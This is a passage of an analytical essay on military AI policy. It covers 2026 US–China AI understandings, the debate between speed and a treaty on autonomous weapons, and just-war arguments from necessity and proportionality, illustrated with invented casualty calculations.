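The two governments went further after a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, agreeing to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which nearly match, but the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "AI".

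A channel of this kind could help after an accident. If a drone attacked the wrong ship, the drone's owner could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. The other government would have to decide whether to believe the explanation, and a sealed record of the kind Gubrud and Altmann propose would give it some reason to do so. The channel does not limit which systems either side deploys. If governments came to rely on it to contain accidents, they might feel freer to deploy systems that could cause them.

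Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Geneva conference. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an agreement on military AI in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries three versions of it, all from Bessent:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
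- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The broadest of these commitments would require a person to take part whenever a drone chose a target, while the narrowest would let a general order an offensive and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. Bessent did not say what counts as "major" or what "involved" means. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

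Bessent also said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips. The American delegation in Geneva remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

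The Shenzhen understanding therefore resembles the "cheap talk" in Baliga and Sjöström's model, which can help rivals in a trust dilemma. But a vague promise carries less information than a precise one, because a government that intends to field fully autonomous drones could make it as easily as one that does not. The two governments could make the understanding more useful, without giving up much, by publishing the same definition of human involvement and then describing to each other how their forces apply it.

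### The case for speed and the case for a treaty

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the United States should not seek such limits at all. They write for the National Institute for Public Policy, which is sceptical of arms control in general. They mainly argue that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general capability that nobody can count. The same model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email "with no inspectable change in inventory". They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote their section on the current state of AI.

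They also expect any limit to favour China. American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty against American companies, they argue, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. China is behind in advanced models and in the chips that run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which other governments knew about but did not punish, and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. They conclude that the United States should deny its adversaries chips and expertise and go "as quickly as possible".

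The argument about counting is strong against a general cap on AI but weaker against narrower limits. Two states could agree to finish certain tests, or to keep a person in charge of each strike, without counting any models. Dodge and Hochberg are also inconsistent about hardware. They say computing power is not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", but their policy relies on controlling who gets advanced chips. They support their doubts about inspection with cases of smuggling and Chinese organisations renting restricted chips through cloud services. Those cases are equally strong evidence against export controls, which would have to work without any Chinese cooperation.

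The claim that a slowdown favours the side that is behind has some support in Gan's model, where a pause lets the follower reduce the time it needs to overtake the leader, but only if the follower cheats or prepares to cheat. If both sides stop, the leader keeps its lead. Governments' positions in Geneva only partly fit the claim. China was open to a protocol and the United States was not, but the most determined opponent was Russia, which is behind both in AI. Russia is also using drones in a war, which probably influenced its position more than its rank in AI did.

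Supporters of a treaty worry mainly about civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned before the Geneva conference that inaction would leave them "dangerously exposed". The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over force. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on any whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Brazil's delegate told the conference that such weapons are already in use. The Associated Press reports that Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups want states to act before the weapons become too common to regulate easily.

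Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the *Guardian* that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. She dismissed an American proposal to spend five years settling a mandate. Speed matters because states have most readily given up weapons that their armies did not yet depend on.

The two sides are largely arguing about different agreements. Dodge and Hochberg oppose limits on a general technology in which both great powers want to lead. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch want rules on a class of weapon, and could count a treaty as a success if it protected civilians from some armies and made the weapons disreputable, even if nobody could inspect them. Such a treaty might do a lot of good without slowing a great power that fears another. To reassure that power, the treaty's supporters would also have to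 answer the sceptics' concerns about cheating. So far they have put much less effort into verification than into the legal text.

### What observation can show without a verified limit

Some participants in the experiment outlined earlier faced a rival whose restraint inspectors had confirmed, but no government has yet been in that position. Armed forces continue to field AI when there is no limit on it, or when nobody can check whether promises to limit it are kept. Their conduct so far cannot show whether they would slow down if they knew that a rival had.

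Israel's use of targeting software and Replicator's focus on China's advantage in numbers suggest that much of the demand for military AI has little to do with a rival's AI. That demand would persist even under a perfectly verified limit. An agreement could reduce the additional haste that comes from expecting a rival to field AI first, but public budgets do not separate spending driven by that haste from other spending on military AI.

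Internal records might show why officials seek waivers, since those who ask the Department of War's monthly board to waive a requirement presumably have to give a reason. If they usually cite Chinese progress, better information about China could remove some of the pressure. If they cite budgets, suppliers or a current war, an agreement with China would probably change little. Researchers could also compare the periods before and after the Shenzhen understanding, but such a vague, unverified promise may have no visible effect even if a clear, verified one would have worked.

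## Moral arguments from necessity and proportionality

The US Department of War made a moral judgement as well as a strategic one when it told its commanders that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. If half-tested drones go wrong, they may kill foreign civilians who had no part in the rivalry. Philosophers of war have long studied when a state may impose such risks to protect its own people. Two of their requirements, necessity and proportionality, apply to a government that fields a weapon early because it expects a rival to do the same.

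### The two requirements

A harm is necessary only if no less harmful means would achieve the legitimate aim, and proportionate only if it is not excessive compared with the good it achieves. McMahan (2016) explains in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello* that a state must meet both requirements when it decides to go to war and again in each act of the war. For example, NATO had a just cause for war when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, but Hurka (2005) notes in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* that most people think fighting would have been horribly wrong because it risked a global nuclear war. An army fighting a proportionate war can still act disproportionately, for instance by killing thousands of civilians to take a trivial objective.

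Hurka argues that the only benefits that count in a war's favour are those contained in its just causes, such as stopping an invasion. A war would be no easier to justify because it happened to end a recession. Harms of every kind count against it, including economic ones. He applies the same rule to single acts of war, and gives testing a new weapon as an example of a benefit that does not count. A defence ministry therefore could not justify civilian deaths by citing data gathered from flying half-tested drones in combat, unless the data helped it stop the aggression it was fighting.

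People usually understand necessity as choosing the least harmful way to stop a threat. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, shows that this fails when the options have different chances of working. Suppose a victim has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if he shoots his attacker dead, but a 50 per cent chance if he disarms her and breaks her rib. Disarming her does less harm, but a rule that always required it would ignore the greater risk to the victim. Lazar would compare each option with every less harmful one and ask whether the extra harm it prevents justifies the extra harm it inflicts. If one option inflicts 10 units of harm and prevents 10, while another inflicts 15 and prevents 14, the second is unnecessary, because it inflicts five more units to prevent only four more. Harm to a bystander counts for more than harm to the attacker.

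Judging proportionality means comparing an option with doing no harm at all, so a harm can be proportionate but unnecessary. In *Proportionality and Responsibility*, Walzer (2020) calls proportionality "a very permissive doctrine", at least as people used to apply it. A government that fears a powerful rival can often show that its weapons are proportionate. Necessity is harder to show, because a single better alternative makes the weapons unnecessary.

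For Lazar, necessity depends on what a reasonable person would believe on the available evidence. If a victim kills an attacker, the killing does not become unnecessary just because a hidden button the victim didn't know about would have raised a barrier between them. A government that refuses to look at evidence of its rival's restraint has a weaker excuse than this victim, though Lazar leaves open when evidence counts as available.

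### Where the law differs

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions contains legal versions of both requirements. It prohibits attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and when several targets offer a "similar military advantage", it requires an army to choose the one that endangers civilians least. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Hurka notes that the US military accepts very similar rules.

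Lazar objects that this second rule lets an army choose a target that puts civilians in much more danger for a slightly greater advantage, as long as the harm is not excessive. He imagines a commander who must kill twenty elite fighters in a block of flats that also houses fifty civilians. Artillery would probably kill the fighters and many of the civilians. Snipers would spare the civilians but let a few fighters escape. Lazar thinks the commander should use the snipers, even though the rule would allow artillery. Strictly, the commander is choosing a method, not a target, and a separate clause requires all feasible precautions in that choice. Lazar would rewrite the rule on targets to match this more flexible clause.

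The law also treats aggressors and defenders alike. Hurka argues that an aggressor's attacks can never be morally proportionate, because they achieve no relevant good. He still thinks the law is probably best as it is, since both sides often believe their cause is just. A more important difference for early deployment is that these legal rules govern attacks, so a government could put an unreliable drone into service without breaking them until the drone fired.

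Some philosophers think a strict moral standard is unworkable in war. In *Can wars be fought justly?*, Statman argues that most fighting would be unjust if every killing had to be necessary. He suggests a more permissive standard for killing combatants. That standard would not help a state whose drones mistook civilian lorries for missile launchers.

### The argument that a rival will field them anyway

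A government could use the two requirements to argue that it must field autonomous weapons early:

1. A state has a duty to protect its people from unjust attack.
2. A rival will soon field autonomous weapons, whatever the state does.
3. If the rival has these weapons and the state does not, the state cannot protect its people adequately.
4. No less harmful means would protect them adequately.
5. The harm from fielding the weapons is not excessive compared with the harm it will prevent.
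6. The state must therefore field autonomous weapons now.

Premises 4 and 5 state the necessity and proportionality conditions. Alone they would make fielding the weapons permissible, and the duty in premise 1 makes it obligatory. Because the conclusion says "now", premise 4 must also rule out delay, since finishing the tests first is one of the less harmful means.

Even a supporter of arms control can accept much of premise 3. In *Predators or Plowshares*, Sparrow (2009) expects that uncrewed weapons will eventually beat crewed ones so reliably that states at war will have to field autonomous weapons or accept a severe disadvantage.

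Premise 4 depends on what else the state could do. Lazar imagines three people who each face a different attacker. Each can survive alone only by killing, but together they could subdue all three attackers without killing anyone. Two rivals with half-tested drones are in a similar position. Neither can bring about mutual restraint alone, so each can truthfully say it has no safe alternative, even though they have one together.

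The comparison is imperfect because Lazar's three defenders are on the same side, while rival states threaten each other. Lazar holds groups such as armies to a collective standard of necessity because their members intend to act together and expect one another to do so. Rival states don't meet these conditions, and he thinks unconnected people have a weaker duty to coordinate. But a state can at least propose acting together, as any of the three defenders can.

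A verifiable agreement would let each state choose joint restraint by itself. If a government can see that its rival is waiting, and would learn in time if the rival stopped waiting, it can wait too, so premise 4 is false. Premise 2 is also false, because the rival's choice then depends on the state's own. Even without an agreement, premise 4 may fail if jamming, or defences that shoot down only incoming drones, would protect people well enough.

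### Fielding now, testing first or holding back together

Suppose a state in a low-level border conflict expects its drones to carry out 1,000 strikes. If it fields them now, 5 per cent of the strikes will kill a civilian by mistake. After a year of tests, 1 per cent will. Its rival's drones will kill 30 of the state's people if both sides field drones now. They will kill a larger number, H, if the rival fields first and the state takes a year to respond. With these invented figures, the state has three options:

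- If it fields its drones now, they kill 50 civilians and it loses 30 people, a total of 80 deaths.
- If it tests first without an agreement, the rival fields its drones in the meantime, and the total is 10 + H.
- If it agrees to mutual restraint and goes on testing, nobody dies from drones as long as the rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state fields its tested drones a year later, and the total is again 10 + H.

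If p is the chance that the rival complies, restraint leads to (1 − p)(10 + H) deaths on average. Restraint is less harmful than fielding now if that number is below 80.

| State's losses if the rival fields first (H) | Total deaths if the state fields now | Total deaths if it tests first without an agreement | Chance of compliance at which restraint is less harmful than fielding now |
|---|---|---|---|
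| 50 | 80 | 60 | any |
| 150 | 80 | 160 | above 50% |
| 400 | 80 | 410 | above 80% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 1,010 | above 92% |

If H is 400, fielding the drones now is proportionate, because it kills 50 foreign civilians and saves at least 370 of the state's people compared with never fielding them. But it may not be necessary. If the rival is 90 per cent likely to comply, restraint would lead on average to the deaths of one foreign civilian and 40 of the state's people. Fielding now would kill 49 more civilians than restraint to save ten of the state's people. If the rival is only 50 per cent likely to comply, fielding now would kill 45 more civilians than restraint but save 170 of the state's people, and the necessity requirement would no longer rule it out.

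Verification can make compliance more likely through inspections and reduce H through early detection. If faster detection cut H from 400 to 150, restraint would require only a 50 per cent chance of compliance instead of 80 per cent. Even with no agreement, the state should still finish its tests if H is below 70.

These sums count every death equally. Hurka thinks a government may give its own civilians somewhat more weight than foreign ones, though he offers no exact ratio. He would weigh its soldiers and foreign civilians about equally, because the soldiers are its own citizens but have accepted the risk of death. If all the state's dead were civilians and each counted double, the 80 per cent in the table would rise to 86 per cent.

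### Objections to restraint

States have no verified limit on autonomous weapons to rely on, and critics can reply that a merely possible treaty protects nobody. But a state can still offer such a limit, and Hurka's account of war as a last resort suggests how to judge the offer. He does not think a state must try every alternative first, since, as Walzer observes, it can always hold another meeting. On his account, the state weighs the good each alternative might do, its chance of success and what would be lost if it failed. A state would lose little by offering to delay deployment for a year if it kept testing while it waited for an answer, but it could lose a lot if its rival used the talks to get ahead.

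A government that helped block a treaty has a weaker claim that it had no alternative. Proportionality also requires comparing an action with what would otherwise have happened, and Mellow (2006) argues in *Counterfactuals and the proportionality criterion* that this baseline must include a moral qualifier. If so, a state probably cannot excuse its weapons by comparing them with a race that its own refusal to negotiate made likely.

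Another objection is that restraint may lead to the deaths of a state's own soldiers. In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser proposed a "principle of unnecessary risk", which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in *Killing from a Safe Distance*. Under this principle, anyone who orders another person to pursue a good goal should, other things being equal, avoid exposing them to potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. Strawser concludes that armed forces have a duty to use uncrewed aircraft.

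But Strawser's principle applies only if the safer means does not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse. Half-tested drones could fail both conditions if they killed more civilians or started an arms race. Strawser was also defending remotely piloted aircraft, which already keep the pilot out of danger. Making them autonomous would mainly protect other troops who need the drone to keep working when it is jammed. According to UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*, Strawser opposes autonomous drones because he thinks a morally responsible person must be involved.

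Walzer goes further and holds that soldiers should accept some extra risk to spare civilians. Olsthoorn doubts that this counts against drones. A drone can fly lower and slower than a crewed aircraft and give its operator a better view, so giving it up to prove one's courage could endanger both soldiers and civilians. But he adds that governments also use drones where they would never have sent a crewed aircraft, and in those cases drones add to the deaths. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, defend some autonomous weapons as long as they redistribute risk fairly. Drones that protect soldiers by exposing foreign civilians to untested software would probably not meet that condition.

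The third objection is that accurate machines could save civilians. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* describes the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that a robot can take greater risks to confirm a target, feels no fear or anger, and can combine information from many sources quickly. Sparrow replies that a machine must distinguish a rifle from a folded umbrella, and a badly wounded soldier from one lying in ambush. It must also judge whether an attack is worth the civilian deaths, which he thought would require human-level general intelligence. He wrote before today's general-purpose models existed, so his forecasts are weak grounds for ruling such machines out.

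Arkin argues for accurate weapons, and a state learns whether a weapon is accurate by testing it. His argument therefore does not support fielding half-tested drones, but it does count against a permanent ban. Suppose crewed weapons would kill 20 civilians in 1,000 strikes under a ban, while tested drones would kill ten in the same strikes. The ban would then lead to ten more civilian deaths even if both sides complied. An agreement to finish certain tests before fielding drones would avoid those additional deaths.

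### Whether the harm of a race counts

Fielding drones could cause harm beyond the mistakes they make. Sparrow accepts that robotic weapons are useful and could make some fighting more ethical, but he fears that if every state pursues them without limits, all may end up worse off than if none had started. Governments may go to war more readily if they expect few casualties. Uncrewed craft could wait for long periods just outside a rival's airspace or waters, leaving the rival little time to judge whether an attack had begun. Opposing patrols would meet more often, and once uncrewed craft fire autonomously, one error could start a war.

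Sparrow would begin by limiting the range and endurance of armed uncrewed craft. If states refused, he would keep these craft a certain distance from other countries in peacetime, or at least cap the firepower of long-range ones. Other states could check a drone's position without reading its software, so a rule about distance would be easier to verify than a ban on autonomy. He also wants states to resist autonomous weapons. He admits that software and civilian research will make this hard to enforce, but he treats the difficulty as a reason to start early.

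These dangers could easily outweigh the drones' direct mistakes. In the worked example, a 1 per cent chance of an accidental war that killed 10,000 people would add 100 expected deaths to the 80 from fielding the drones now. A government might answer that it is not responsible for how its rival reacts. Hurka imagines a state that defends itself successfully against its eastern neighbour. This success persuades the state's western neighbour to arm, which leads to an arms race and eventually a war further west. He thinks this later war hardly counts against the state's defence, and many people would say that those who start the war are responsible for it.

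But Hurka's state is under attack, unlike a state that fields drones early. The rival's reaction also may not be wrong, because a rival that fields drones out of fear of the state's drones is acting on the same six-step argument. If the argument justifies one of them, it justifies both, so neither can dismiss the other's response as somebody else's wrongdoing.

Even if the rival does act wrongly, Hurka doubts that a state may ignore all the resulting harm. He finds it very hard to accept that NATO could have disregarded the risk of nuclear war in 1968, as this would imply. He considers an intermediate view, on which a state may discount harm if another's wrongful choice only changes how much damage the state's own act does, but not if that choice starts a new harmful process. A rival's build-up is a new process, so on this view the harm from a race would count in full. Hurka leaves the matter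 unresolved. Unless a state can discount nearly all the harm from its rival's response, Premise 5 is harder to defend than it appears from a count of mistaken strikes.

### Building a weapon and striking first

Deploying a weapon before a rival does is a little like attacking before a rival does. Under an old legal standard, a state may strike first only if an attack is imminent. A preventive war responds to a distant danger, such as a rival's growing power. Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* sets a standard between the two, which he calls "sufficient threat". Under this standard, a state may strike first only if the enemy clearly intends harm and is actively preparing it, and waiting would greatly increase the risk.

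Walzer thinks Israel met this standard in June 1967. Egypt had moved troops into the Sinai, closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and announced that it would aim to destroy Israel if war broke out. He defends Israel's first strike even though he thinks Egypt probably did not intend to start the fighting.

A rival that is only developing drones is far from such a threat. Walzer says that the military preparation typical of an arms race counts as one only if it breaks a formal or tacit limit. By this standard, a state could not justify bombing a rival's drone factory, and proposals to deter AI projects by sabotage face much the same objection. Hurka likewise suggests that if the fear of future aggression is not enough to justify force, Israel was wrong to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Dipert (2006) is less strict, and in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the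 Morality of War* thinks that the morality of preventive war depends on how well a state knows the threat.

Under Walzer's exception, an agreement can change the moral significance of a build-up, because a state that secretly breaks a limit gives better evidence of hostile intent than one that arms when no limit exists. However, a false accusation of cheating could become a pretext for war.

Building a weapon needs less justification than attacking, because building it need not kill anyone and the state can reverse the decision. A threat that is only possible can justify precautions but not an attack. The risk to others grows as a weapon moves from the laboratory to storage and then to patrols, so each step should require stronger evidence of a threat. A guess about a rival's plans may be a good enough reason to finish a prototype, but it is a poor reason to fly half-tested drones near the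 rival's troops, because the drones could kill people before the rival had done anything.

### After a rival breaks the agreement

Suppose two rivals agree to keep autonomous drones out of service for a year and to have a person approve every strike near civilians. Inspectors then find that one of them has fielded its drones and is letting them choose targets in towns. Each state promised to wait in return for the other's doing the same, so the state that kept the agreement no longer owes it to its rival to wait. If the treaty has other members, the state may still owe restraint to those that have complied.

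The promise about civilians is different because the people it protects did not break the agreement, and their claim not to be killed never depended on their government's good behaviour. The law takes a similar position. Hurka notes that Additional Protocol I bans using civilians as shields, but that one side's violation does not release the other from its obligations. Some of the writers he discusses would still blame the side that hid among civilians for many of the deaths. They would have less reason to do so when a drone mistook a civilian for a soldier, since the rival's cheating did not put that person in the drone's path. The governments that reserved the right to answer gas with gas treated the whole ban as a bargain, although gas dropped on a city would have killed people who had no say in that bargain.

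The response to a violation must also be necessary and proportionate, but it need not match the violation. In The New Republic's *On Proportionality*, Walzer contrasts proportionality with a family feud, in which three deaths call for exactly three in return. If a rival secretly fields 50 drones, the state may need only better jamming, or it may need 80 drones of its own.

A violation can still make a more harmful response necessary, because mutual restraint is no longer possible. In the worked example, a state that expected to lose 400 people while it finished its tests could deploy its drones immediately. It would kill 40 more civilians than if it waited, but save up to 370 of its own people. It could defend that choice without giving the civilians' lives any less weight than before. The case for skipping the tests would be much weaker if the drones had nearly passed them when the rival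 cheated. A state that wants to protect civilians therefore has a reason to keep testing throughout the agreement.
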